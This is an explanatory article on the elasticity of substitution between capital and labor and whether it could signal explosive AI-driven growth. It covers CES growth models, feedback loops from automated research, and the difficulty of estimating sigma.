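# Can the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor warn of explosive AI-driven growth?

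## What is the elasticity of substitution, and why might it give warning?

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, written σ (sigma), measures how easily producers can replace workers with machines, or machines with workers. John Hicks introduced the concept in 1932, and Joan Robinson independently reached an equivalent formula a year later. It is a standard tool in the economics of wages, taxation and growth. Artificial intelligence has widened interest in it, because in many growth models the long-run effect of AI depends on whether σ is above or below one. If machines can replace labor easily enough, an economy can keep growing just by building more of them, and in some models the growth rate then rises without limit. Some economists have therefore proposed watching σ, along with capital's share of income and the slow sectors that hold growth back, for signs that such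 an acceleration is coming.

### Output, income and growth

A production function is a formula for the most output an economy can get from given amounts of capital and labor. Capital (K) is the durable things people have made for use in production, such as factories, trucks, software, and the chips in a data center. Labor (L) is hours of work. Reducing a whole economy to two inputs is a drastic simplification. Miller (2008), in *An Assessment of CES and Cobb-Douglas Production Functions*, notes that capital includes everything from steel mills to palm pilots. The paper opens with Robert Solow's 1957 remark that talking seriously about such a function takes more than the usual "willing suspension of disbelief". Solow still used one, as do most economists who model AI and growth.

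The income from production goes partly to workers and partly to the owners of capital. The labor share is the workers' fraction, which the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), measures as compensation as a percentage of output. The capital share is the rest. Some income mixes the two. A plumber who owns her business earns both pay for her work and a return on her van and tools, and, as Miller points out, researchers have to decide how to split it.

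Prices connect these shares to the production function. The wage, w, is the price of an hour of labor, and the rental price, r, is the cost of using a unit of capital for a year, including interest, wear and any change in the machine's price. In a competitive market each input earns its marginal product, the output that one more unit of it adds. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give the usual reason: a rival would outbid any employer who paid less, and an employer who had to pay more would do better to let the worker go. If doubling both inputs doubles output, these payments add up to total output, so the two shares sum to one.

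Output can also grow faster than the inputs do. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in measured capital and labor does not explain. For American private nonfarm business in 2025, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts output growth at 2.6 percent. Capital input grew 2.7 percent and labor input 1.1 percent, for a weighted average of 1.7 percent. That leaves TFP growth of 0.8 percent, after rounding. Because TFP growth is a remainder, it includes the effects of better technology and management, as well as any errors in measuring the other numbers.

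"Explosive growth" has two meanings in this literature. The first is very fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, count growth as explosive when a year's world output, adjusted for inflation, exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Using the earlier peak excludes recoveries from disasters. Other writers set the threshold at 20 percent a year. At 30 percent growth, output doubles in under three years, compared with more than twenty at 3 percent. The second meaning is a growth rate that itself keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek distinguish a milder case, in which the rate rises without bound but is finite at every date, from a more extreme one, in which output would reach infinity in finite time. An economy growing at a steady 30 percent would be explosive only in the first sense. If growth instead rose from 2 percent to 3 and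 then 4, with no ceiling, it would be explosive in the second sense long before it reached 30 percent.

### The elasticity and the division of income

Suppose labor becomes one percent more expensive relative to capital. Firms that want to produce the same output will use more capital per worker, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage increase. Capital per worker rises by half a percent if σ is 0.5 and by two percent if σ is 2. If σ is 0, firms use the same mix whatever the prices, just as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels however expensive wheels become. If σ is infinite, the two inputs are perfect substitutes and firms buy only the cheaper one.

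In general σ could vary with the mix of inputs. The most common formula in this field assumes that it does not, hence its name, the constant elasticity of substitution or CES production function. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Solow introduced the standard version in 1961. A later variant, which suits questions about technology better, is

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

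Here Y is output. A rise in A is capital-augmenting progress, which acts like having more capital, and a rise in B is labor-augmenting progress, which acts like having more workers. At σ = 1 the exponent ρ is zero and this expression is undefined, so the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = (AK)^a (BL)^(1−a), replaces it. In that function, capital's share equals the fixed number a.

Economists call capital and labor gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. If σ is above one and L is zero, the formula reduces to Y = AK, so an economy with no workers would still produce something. If σ is below one, output falls to zero as labor does, however many machines there are.

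Even when capital and labor are gross substitutes, an extra machine raises a worker's marginal product, and so the wage, as long as σ is finite. Pay can therefore rise while labor's share of income falls. The interpretation of σ also depends on which capital and which labor it refers to. In a model of developing economies, *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) applies the terms "gross substitutes" and "gross complements" only to AI capital and formally employed workers, and gives ordinary physical capital a separate elasticity of one with respect to that pair.

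From the definition of σ it is a short step to a rule about income. Capital income is rK and labor income is wL, so their ratio equals capital per worker, K/L, divided by the relative price of labor, w/r. But K/L moves in proportion to (w/r)^σ. Dividing by w/r takes one off the exponent:

rK / wL = constant × (w/r)^(σ − 1).

When labor becomes more expensive relative to capital, firms use more capital, but each unit of it earns less compared with an hour of work. Capital's share of income rises if σ is above one, because the first effect is larger, and falls if σ is below one, because the second is larger.

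In a hypothetical economy, capital starts with 40 percent of income, so the ratio of capital income to labor income is 40/60, or 0.67. Wages then double relative to the rental price of capital.

| σ | Capital per worker | Capital income ÷ labor income | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises 41% | 0.47 | about 32% |
| 1 | doubles | 0.67 | 40% |
| 1.25 | rises 138% | 0.79 | about 44% |

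A doubling of relative wages is a very large change, yet its effects on the share are not enormous. The differences in shares that would distinguish a σ of 0.9 from a σ of 1.1 are much smaller.

The rule also assumes that A and B stay constant. Suppose that wages double because B has doubled, so that each worker now does the work of two. An effective unit of labor still costs the same, so the shares do not change, whatever σ is. Miller reports that American factor shares were roughly constant for decades after the Second World War while capital per worker kept rising, and that this at first led many economists to believe that σ was one. Steady labor-augmenting progress would have produced the same pattern with σ well below one.

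### From a parameter to a warning

The case for σ as a warning rests on an assumed order of events. AI makes machines better at doing what people do, so σ rises. Once σ passes one, building machines can sustain growth without more workers. Firms build them, and capital takes a growing share of income, but output growth rises noticeably only when machines have become a large part of production. If events happen in that order, σ rises before growth does, possibly long before. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus simulated an economy with σ at 1.25 from the start and capital improving by 10 percent a year, and growth took about 70 years to become extremely fast. He also turned the general idea into a set of tests on American data.

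σ is a constant in the CES formula, but the warning is a change in σ. Trammell and Korinek describe Nordhaus's approach as one in which AI alters the model's parameters "behind the scenes", and nothing inside the model explains when or how fast this happens. So even a careful estimate from thirty years of data is at best an average over a period in which σ may have been at its old value nearly the whole time.

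Economists have long used warning signs of recessions. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* sorts economic statistics into leading indicators, such as housing permits and new orders, which tend to turn before the economy does; coincident indicators, such as employment and production, which turn with it; and lagging indicators, such as the average length of unemployment, which turn afterwards. *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators* (Moore and Shiskin, 1967) sets out six criteria for grading such series, three of which apply directly to explosive growth.

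A leading indicator has to move before the event it predicts, and by a fairly regular interval. It also has to measure something with a key role in the process. Moore and Shiskin insist that a series deserves little weight otherwise, however good its record. Finally, statisticians have to be able to measure it in time. A figure that arrives five or six months late is of little use for spotting a recession, and the Conference Board rejects every quarterly series for this reason. This standard is probably too strict for a transformation that would take years, where even an annual figure might be timely enough.

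Recessions recur, so analysts can check a warning rule against past cases, but even tested rules misfire. Three straight monthly falls in the Conference Board's leading index gave false alarms in 1966, 1978, 1987 and 1995. World output, by contrast, has never grown by 30 percent in a year, so there is no past case on which to check whether any statistic leads such growth. The case for an indicator of explosive growth therefore depends almost entirely on the second requirement, the right reason, and so on theory.

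Of the three candidates, σ is closest to the supposed cause, but it can give warning only if economists can estimate it soon enough and precisely enough to see it pass one. No firm or agency records σ, so economists have to infer it from how prices and quantities move together. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a monthly set of indicators in the line of Nordhaus's tests, leaves it out because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. Even a timely and precise estimate might give no warning. Trammell and Korinek discuss models, inspired by the economist Robin Hanson, in which robots could always replace workers perfectly but at first cost more than the wage. Nobody builds robots until their price falls far enough relative to the wage, and then growth jumps without any change in σ.

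The capital share, by contrast, is easy to obtain, since official statistics on the labor share come out every quarter, but it is harder to tell why it has moved. If wages halve relative to the rental price of capital in the example above, with σ at 0.5, capital's share rises from 40 to about 49 percent. That is a bigger increase than the one in the table, even though machines are poor substitutes for workers in this economy. One would expect the capital share to rise on the way to explosive growth, but also in several other situations.

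The remaining candidate is the Baumol bottleneck, a slowly improving activity that takes a growing share of spending and so holds back total growth. It is named after the economist William Baumol, who studied activities such as live performance, where productivity hardly improves. Nordhaus gives the example of an economy that makes only information and handicrafts, in which information gets cheaper every year. If consumers don't readily accept information in place of handicrafts, they spend a growing share of their money on handicrafts, and total growth falls toward the slow growth of handicrafts. The elasticity here is between two products, so it can be low even where machines easily replace workers within each industry. Unlike the first two signs, a continuing shift of spending toward the slow sectors is evidence against an approaching explosion, while a reversal would be evidence for one.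 The reversal would give warning only if it showed up in spending data before total growth picked up.

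## Why does it matter whether the elasticity is above one?

An economy that keeps saving and investing gives its workers more and more equipment. Economists have long asked whether this alone can raise output forever, or whether extra machines eventually add so little that growth stops. In the CES function, investment alone can sustain endless growth only if σ is above one and machines are productive enough. With ordinary parameter values, machines are not productive enough, even when σ is above one.

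### What happens as capital piles up

Dividing the CES function by K gives output per unit of capital:

Y/K = [A^ρ + (BL/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

If capital per worker grows without limit while A and B stay fixed, BL/K shrinks toward zero. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, and because a tiny number raised to a negative power is huge, the second term dominates. Output per unit of capital then falls toward zero, and total output approaches a ceiling of BL. When σ equals one, output per unit of capital still falls toward zero, but slowly enough that total output has no ceiling. When σ is above one, ρ is positive, so the second term shrinks toward zero and output per unit of capital falls only toward A.

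Nobody observes A directly. But capital's share of income in this function equals (AK/Y)^ρ, so one can work out the floor from today's capital share, π, and today's ratio of output to capital:

floor = (Y₀/K₀) · π^(σ/(σ−1)).

The floor is what a unit of capital would produce without any labor. If capital and labor are perfect substitutes, the exponent is one, and machines alone would produce exactly what they earn now. At a lower σ they would produce less, because part of their current earnings depends on having workers to run them.

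Each year the economy saves and invests a share s of its output Y, and a fraction d of its capital K wears out. Capital therefore grows at the rate s(Y/K) − d. Since Y/K keeps falling toward its floor, growth lasts forever only if s times that floor exceeds d.

Suppose an economy has a constant workforce, saves 25 percent of its output, and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year. At first, capital earns 40 percent of income and is worth three years of output. Investment therefore starts at 8.3 percent of the capital stock a year, well above the 5 percent that wears out, so the economy grows.

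| σ | Output if capital rose 1,000-fold | Floor on Y/K | Saving rate × floor | Output when growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 0 | 0 | 1.27 times |
| 1 | 16 times | 0 | 0 | 1.41 times |
| 1.25 | 51 times | 0.003 | 0.1% | 1.45 times |
| 2 | 176 times | 0.053 | 1.3% | 1.54 times |
| infinite | 401 times | 0.133 | 3.3% | 1.80 times |

Even perfect substitution isn't enough to sustain growth in this economy, since 3.3 percent is less than 5. Growth stops once output is 80 percent above its starting level. To keep growing by saving alone with perfect substitution, the economy would have to save 37.5 percent of its output, or its machines would have to become 1.5 times as productive. At σ = 2 they would have to become 3.75 times as productive, and at σ = 1.25 about 59 times. If σ rose from 0.9 to 1.1, growth would hardly change.

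The possibility of perpetual growth goes back to Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), the paper that founded modern growth theory. Solow was replying to Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, whose models allowed no substitution, so machines beyond what the workforce could operate stood idle. He showed that if substitution is easy, an economy that is productive enough and saves enough can raise capital and income per worker without limit, even with no technical progress. *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow* (de La Grandville, 2007) recounts his example, in which σ is 2 and income per head grows forever if s is at least n/a², where n is the growth rate of the workforce and a is the weight on capital. This is the same test as above, with a² as the floor. Because Solow counted output after replacing worn-out machines, saving only has to keep up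 with the growth of the workforce.

John Pitchford extended the analysis to every value of σ, in a paper reprinted in Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky's *Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics* (2004). He pointed out that an economy's path depends on the weight on capital as well as on σ, and he thought economists knew nothing about that weight. He also found that when growth lasts forever, it slows toward its long-run rate. So a high σ combined with high saving gives lasting growth, but not accelerating growth.

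The value of σ needed for permanent growth also differs from one. De La Grandville (1989), in *In Quest of the Slutsky Diamond*, argued that σ bears on whether sustained growth exists at all, and his later paper gives a formula for the threshold that depends on saving. Adapted to the economy in the table, with saving doubled to 50 percent, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.2. For production functions in which σ varies, Palivos and Karagiannis show that the relevant value is the one σ takes as capital becomes very abundant. A σ that eventually exceeds one guarantees a floor under the marginal product of capital, though some functions have a floor even without such a σ. An estimate of σ at today's ratio of capital to labor doesn't establish its value when capital is far more abundant.

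### When the machines improve

The border at one matters much more if machines keep getting better. Let A rise by 2 percent a year in the same economy. With σ below one, better machines are of little use, because workers are the scarce input, and growth still dies out. With σ equal to one, growth settles at a steady 1.3 percent. With σ above one, the floor itself rises by 2 percent a year, and sooner or later s times the floor passes d. From then on capital can grow without help from labor, and it grows faster each year. Once machines produce nearly everything,

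growth ≈ 2% + sA − d.

Growth is 7 percent when A reaches 0.4, 17 percent when A doubles to 0.8, and 37 percent after one more doubling. When A grows by 2 percent a year, each doubling takes 35 years, so the explosion is slow. If machines improved by 10 percent a year and were perfect substitutes for workers from the start, growth would begin at about 5.5 percent and pass 30 percent after about 22 years. Trammell and Korinek imagine robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next.

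They also give a reason to expect machines to improve faster once σ is above one. While labor is the bottleneck, inventions that make workers more productive tend to be more profitable. Once capital can produce without labor, improving machines becomes more profitable because there are so many more of them. On this view, a rise in σ would itself redirect invention toward raising A. That seems plausible, but it gives little indication of how long the redirection would take.

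Trammell and Korinek argue that, under the usual assumptions about savers, the saving rate cannot fall quickly enough as people get richer to prevent the acceleration. They add that growth is rapid unless saving is negligible or A is very low. The second exception deserves more attention than it usually gets, since A is too low in the economy above.

AI might raise it a great deal. Erdil and Besiroglu treat AI systems as additional workers that firms can buy, and combine them with ordinary capital in a Cobb-Douglas function. If one counts the computers as capital, as national accounts do, this makes capital a perfect substitute for human labor even though workers and ordinary equipment combine with an elasticity of one. With no technical progress at all, output grows by more than 30 percent a year if

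cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7).

The estimated cost of an AI worker, about $15,000, is based on a figure of 10^15 operations per second for the human brain and the price of computing on a high-end chip. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough to produce growth of 30 percent. This means that a dollar of machinery yields $1.50 of output a year, about eleven times the floor for perfect substitutes in the table. Nearly all of the explosive growth comes from this assumption about the cost of AI workers, and very little from σ.

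This assumption is fragile. If the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, also within the range of estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, which would make up a tenfold difference in a little over eight years. But they leave out the cost of robot bodies, though they cite a figure of about $100,000 for an industrial welding system. If every AI worker needed one of those, the required saving rate would be 83 percent, so the argument is much more convincing for office work than for construction or nursing. Their basic calculation also ignores depreciation. They report that depreciation of 30 percent a year would double the required saving rate to 40 percent, and their cost estimate assumes that a chip lasts three years.

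### Explosive growth without a high elasticity

Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build more machines without labor, while making consumer goods still requires labor and follows a Cobb-Douglas production function. Capital grows at a constant, fast rate, consumption grows at a fixed fraction of that rate, and labor's share of income never falls. They treat the case as a technicality because it requires σ to be exactly one in consumer goods. But it shows that the most important factor is how easily machines can replace workers in making machines, which could be a small part of the economy.

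A more important exception is research. In the standard model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the level of technology, T, grows at a rate proportional to

T^(−β) · R^λ,

where R is research effort. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and a λ below one means that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. To keep technology growing at a steady rate, research effort has to keep growing too, and each percent of growth in effort supports λ/β percent of growth in technology. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate this ratio at about one third for the American economy. It is a reason to expect slow growth when the number of researchers depends on population.

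Suppose now that machines do the research and that their number rises in step with output. One percent more research leads to a third of a percent more technology. If labor limits production, as it does in the long run with σ below one, output also rises by a third of a percent. That pays for a third of a percent more research, and the loop fades. At σ = 1 the loop is stronger, because part of the extra output goes into ordinary capital, which raises output again. With a capital exponent of 0.4, the third of a percent becomes 0.56, which is still too little. With an exponent of 0.7 it becomes 1.1, and each round is bigger than the one before. Writing a for the exponent, growth explodes if

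λ/β + a > 1.

When this holds, the model's output reaches infinity in finite time, which is more extreme than the result of a σ above one when machines improve at a steady rate. Trammell and Korinek use this condition, as do Erdil and Besiroglu in different notation. Given the Bloom estimate, Erdil and Besiroglu's version requires a to be at least 0.68. They argue that AI able to do people's work would raise a well above that, since firms could then buy more of every important input, including labor, and doubling all the inputs should roughly double output. In that case capital can replace labor everywhere, and machine research adds to an acceleration that might have happened anyway.

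The loop affects whether σ works as a warning only when goods production still depends on people, and it then requires higher returns to research than the Bloom average. The ratio λ/β has to exceed 0.6 with a capital exponent of 0.4, and it has to exceed one if σ is below one. Trammell and Korinek collect evidence that the ratio might be high enough. One study they cite puts it at about 0.6 for the whole economy after adjusting for the fall in researchers' average ability as their numbers grew, a problem that copies of the best AI model would not have. For semiconductors they get a ratio of about 5. For AI software they get one above one, because the computing needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year while the number of researchers has grown a little more slowly. These industry figures are probably too high, because chip designers have borrowed ideas, tools and materials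 from the rest of the economy, and the calculation treats all the resulting progress as the product of their own research.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Their simulation, fitted to trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years with full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors.

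Even if the loop fades in the long run, growth could be fast for a while. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity has doubled about every ten months. Such a workforce could invent a machine that replaces labor in production, so a rise in σ might result from the acceleration in research rather than cause it.

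### Bottlenecks inside research

Substitution also matters within research, where the inputs include computing power and thinking. AI researchers need computing power to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models research effort as a CES function of these two inputs and considers the case where AI can do all of the thinking. By the same algebra as before, if the two are gross complements and the stock of chips is fixed, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. The value of σ could therefore be decisive in a few laboratories even if it is irrelevant in the wider economy.

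In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) leaves out experiments and models how the tasks of AI research fit together. He assumes the tasks are complements, with a cross-task elasticity of 0.61, and holds computing power and the number of human researchers constant. AI progress can still accelerate without limit if, fast enough, AI both takes over a growing share of the tasks and gets more done per chip on the tasks it already does. Both are needed because automation alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, while with efficiency gains alone the remaining human tasks limit progress. A lower elasticity raises the required pace of automation, but no single value separates explosion from stagnation. When the model is fitted to recent data, an explosion requires each return to exceed one. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the growing share and 1.07 for efficiency,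 both with wide ranges, and an explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations. This is an explosion in the quality of AI, which would raise output only as firms put it to use.

Another objection is that research takes time however many researchers there are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many engineers join the team, because someone has to find, build and test each improvement before starting on the next. The usual formula, R^λ, has no such limit. Trammell adds one and lets it rise over time as tools for dividing and coordinating work improve. If the tools improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the limit makes no difference. If they improve more slowly, the explosion comes later or, at worst,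 growth settles at a higher but steady rate instead. Trammell still thinks an explosion is likely, but past data on λ/β can no longer establish it, because it also depends on how fast the limit rises, which hardly anyone has measured.

Trammell and Korinek raise two further doubts. First, if useful research needs information that only real economic activity generates, such as what people learn on the job, then even a huge number of brilliant virtual researchers would have to wait for it. Second, a firm invests in an invention for the profits it will earn until someone invents something better. If inventions came faster and faster, those profits would last for less and less time, and firms would stop paying for research before growth exploded. This second argument depends on research being done for private profit, so it seems weaker where governments compete for technological leadership.

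### Land, law and delay

Natural resources limit growth by either route, but the limits may be distant. Trammell and Korinek add land to the model as a third input with a fixed 5 percent share of income. Under full automation of production, growth then no longer accelerates but holds steady at 20 times the rate of technical progress, so 1 percent progress would give 20 percent growth. When capital has a share of one third, the multiple is only 1.5. Land's share might not stay at 5 percent, though, if resources are hard to replace. Erdil and Besiroglu look at physical quantities and find room for energy use to grow about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold. At 30 percent a year, output takes almost 18 years to grow a hundredfold, so an explosion could last about that long before land stopped it, even if nobody learned to use land more efficiently.

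Delay is a more serious objection. If automation raised output ten-thousandfold but took 80 years, growth would average only 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition. Growth would then average 36 percent a year over 30 years, above their threshold for explosive growth, or 26 percent over 40 years, below it. They reply that growth would be concentrated toward the end, as machines took over the last and most valuable tasks.

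They also doubt that regulation could delay something so profitable by decades. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers took both abroad anyway. This one case is weak evidence about data centers, which are large and easy to find. They answer the objection that electricity and computers never sped up growth by arguing that neither allowed firms to manufacture labor. If AI can do nearly all the work that people do, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They call any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low, but they warn against confidence either way because the models have to describe an economy very different from any that economists have fitted them to.

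A σ above one is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for explosive growth. It would be necessary if research continued to depend on people, or if the returns to automated research were too low to sustain the loop. It would be sufficient only if machines could produce enough without workers to cover their own replacement, and then kept improving. Economists who knew σ exactly would still need to know how much those machines could produce on their own. They could calculate this from σ and the capital share only if the CES formula holds at mixes of capital and labor far from today's.

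## How is the elasticity estimated, and why do the answers differ?

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 published estimates of σ for *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* and noted that a researcher could find some support among them for any value between 0 and 1.5. Poor data explain part of the disagreement, but even perfect records of output, capital, labor and their prices would not determine σ, because many values are consistent with the same records.

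### One set of data, many elasticities

Suppose that over a few decades capital per worker rises by 65 percent. That is 0.5 log points, a log point being a difference of one in natural logarithms. Meanwhile capital's share of income goes from 36 to 40 percent. In the CES function, the ratio of capital income to labor income is

rK / wL = (AK / BL)^ρ.

This ratio goes from 0.56 to 0.67, a rise of 0.17 log points. If g is the growth of A minus the growth of B, then

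0.17 = [(σ − 1)/σ] × (0.5 + g).

This is one equation with two unknowns, σ and g, so it has many solutions.

| σ | Technical change that fits the data |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | B grows by 0.67 log points more than A (B/A rises 95%) |
| 0.9 | B grows by 2.03 more (B/A rises 7.6-fold) |
| 1 | none |
| 1.1 | A grows by 1.37 more (A/B rises 3.9-fold) |
| 1.25 | A grows by 0.35 more (A/B rises 42%) |
| 1.51 | A and B grow equally |
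| 2 | B grows by 0.16 more (B/A rises 17%) |

If σ is 1.25, capital's share of income rose because machines became more numerous and improved faster than workers, for whom they are gross substitutes. If σ is 0.5, the share rose because workers improved so fast that effective capital per effective worker fell by 0.17 log points, making capital the scarcer input. Values of σ close to one require an enormous bias in technical change, since shares then hardly respond to effective capital per effective worker, and a σ of exactly one cannot fit the rise because shares would be constant.

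Output data would not help, because they give only a weighted average of the growth in A and the growth in B, and the problem is the difference between them. A longer series would not help either, because each extra year adds another unknown g along with another equation. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved the general result in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*. Oberfield and Raval, who estimate substitution from data on individual plants, explain that identifying σ requires the prices of capital and labor to move for reasons independent of the bias of technical change. For example, a new tax on machinery makes capital more expensive without changing what machines can do, so σ can be estimated from how firms respond.

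Such events are uncommon, and researchers have more often assumed something about g. A large part of the literature sets it to zero, according to *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change* (2018). In the example, that assumption gives a σ of 1.51. It could badly mislead anyone watching σ for signs of explosive growth. If AI made workers much more productive while machines remained poor substitutes for them, with σ at 0.5, an economist who assumed g = 0 could report that σ had risen well above one.

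### Inferring σ from prices

Most estimates come from first-order conditions, the equations that describe a firm's most profitable choice of inputs. Since capital earns its marginal product, the CES function implies, with p as the price of output,

log(K/Y) = constant − σ log(r/p) + (σ − 1) log A.

A researcher can therefore regress the ratio of capital to output on the rental price, and the slope gives σ. The same reasoning for workers leads to

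log(Y/L) = constant + σ log(w/p) + (1 − σ) log B.

Researchers can't observe A or B, so they usually represent them by a time trend or leave them in the error term. Either way, the estimated slope is right only if prices moved for reasons unrelated to the part of A or B that remains in the error term.

This is hard to believe for wages. Over long periods, wages rise largely because workers become more productive. If wages and output per worker both grow in step with B, a regression without a good measure of B gives a slope of one, whatever σ is. Comparisons between countries have the same weakness, as Marc Nerlove pointed out in 1967, because rich countries tend to have both efficient workers and high wages. Gechert and colleagues find that estimates average 1.1 from the wage equation and 0.5 from the capital equation. After they allow for other differences between studies, the wage equation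 still gives a σ almost 0.3 higher.

The equation for capital probably errs in the other direction. Most firms own their machines, so there is no rent to record, and researchers have to construct r from interest rates, depreciation, taxes and the price of new equipment. Random errors in r pull the slope toward zero. So does firms' slow response to prices, since a firm with a ten-year-old assembly line doesn't replace it the moment machines get cheaper.

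Chirinko and Mallick (2014) tried to remove the delay in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*. Their data cover the 35 industries that made up the American economy from 1960 to 2005. They passed each series through a low-pass filter, a weighted moving average over seven years that keeps movements lasting eight years or more and suppresses faster ones. Then they tested whether the ratio of capital to output grew faster in industries where capital was getting cheaper faster. They included a separate term for each year to absorb anything that affected all industries alike, including economy-wide technical change.

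Their estimate of σ is 0.41, with a standard error of 0.03. Unfiltered data give 0.23, and a filter that keeps only the fast movements gives 0.19, so ignoring delay roughly halves the estimate. Measuring output as value added, which excludes materials bought from other firms, raises the estimate from 0.41 to 0.54.

Chirinko and Mallick also tried to address the technology problem, with mixed success. In one version they subtracted the labor equation from the capital equation, which removes technical change that helps both inputs equally, and estimated σ at 0.33. But the subtraction doesn't remove the difference between A and B, which is what makes σ impossible to identify. A better test used federal tax rates on capital income to predict changes in the cost of capital. Tax rates are close to the independent price movement that the 1978 result requires, and this test gave a σ of 0.45, with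 a standard error of 0.10. To use tax rates, they had to drop the terms for each year, so a technological trend that coincided with tax changes could still distort the result. Dropping those terms made little difference in their main regression, which is somewhat reassuring.

If the true σ is one, random error in the measured cost of capital seems unlikely to explain the estimates. By their calculation, such errors would have to make up at least 60 percent of the variation in that cost. *U.S. Elasticities of Substitution and Factor Augmentation at the Industry Level* (Young, 2012) also used first-order conditions for 35 industries over the same years. It estimated the growth of A and B alongside σ and concluded that the economy-wide σ is probably below 0.62.

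### Estimating the whole system at once

Another approach estimates the production function and the first-order conditions together, requiring σ to be the same in every equation. It usually comes with normalization. In the ordinary CES formula, a change in σ alters the curvature of the function but also shifts the output and income shares it implies at any given mix of inputs, so the effects are hard to separate. Normalization forces all candidate functions through one common point, usually the average of the sample:

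Y/Y₀ = [π₀ (A·K/K₀)^ρ + (1 − π₀)(B·L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The subscript 0 marks values at that point, π₀ is capital's share there, and A and B start from one. Because π₀ comes directly from the data, there are fewer unknowns to estimate.

León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) tested the approach in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* by generating artificial data from economies with a known σ and checking which methods could recover it. Joint systems did better than single equations, especially with normalization. Without normalization, the estimates tended toward one. In studies using real data, normalization lowers the estimate by almost 0.3 on average, according to Gechert and colleagues.

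The impossibility result still holds because the systems need an assumption about how A and B move. Researchers typically let them grow at constant rates or follow a smooth curve. If the assumption holds, steady progress cannot explain sudden movements in shares, so researchers can use those movements to help estimate σ. That seems reasonable for studying several decades without abrupt technical change. It is much less suitable for detecting the arrival of powerful AI, because a burst of biased technical change from AI would violate the assumption.

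The results also depend on how one groups the inputs. Jerbashian (2024), in *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, applied a normalized system to nine European countries, mostly for 1996 to 2020. With all capital grouped together, the elasticity between capital and labor was below one. He then separated computing equipment and intellectual property from other capital, estimated their elasticities, and calculated an implied elasticity for capital as a whole, which was above one. This implied figure was even higher than his elasticity between labor and the computing-and-intellectual-property group, so it cannot be a simple average of the elasticities for the two kinds of capital and probably deserves little weight. Still, the two results fell on opposite sides of one even though the countries and years were the same and the methods were similar.

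*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers at AI companies. The estimate is 2.58 when computing power is measured as all research computing, and −0.10, effectively zero, when it is measured as the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models.

### Trends across countries

The best-known estimate above one comes from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who in 2014 tried to explain why labor's share of income had fallen in so many countries. Equipment had become cheaper nearly everywhere, but faster in some countries than in others. By the CES formula, a one percent fall in the rental price of capital raises capital's share by σ − 1 percent. Karabarbounis and Neiman compared long-run trends in labor's share and the price of investment goods, found that the two tended to fall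 together, and estimated σ at about 1.25. At that value, cheaper equipment would account for about half of the global decline in labor's share.

The method assumes that countries with unusually rapid falls in equipment prices did not also have unusual trends in A. It also uses the purchase price of equipment as a stand-in for its rental price. Glover and Short (2019) criticize this step in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?* because the rental price also depends on interest rates. When equipment gets cheaper, people invest more, and their consumption rises to a higher level at a slowing rate. In the standard growth model, slower consumption growth goes with lower interest rates, so rental prices keep falling after purchase prices have leveled off, and capital's share keeps changing too. A researcher who looks only at purchase prices therefore attributes a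 large change in shares to a small fall in price, and estimates σ to be further from one than it is.

Glover and Short reproduced Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimates, which average 1.26. When they added consumption growth to the measure of the rental price, the average fell to about 1.1. Karabarbounis and Neiman had also used a statistical procedure that gives little or no weight to outlying countries, and replacing it with a more standard one brought the average down to 1.07. Even without these corrections, the estimate dropped to about 1.0 when Glover and Short lowered the minimum data required from each country from fifteen years to ten. Their preferred estimate, from roughly 80 countries, is 0.97. The original result therefore looks fragile, since any of these three defensible changes removes much of it.

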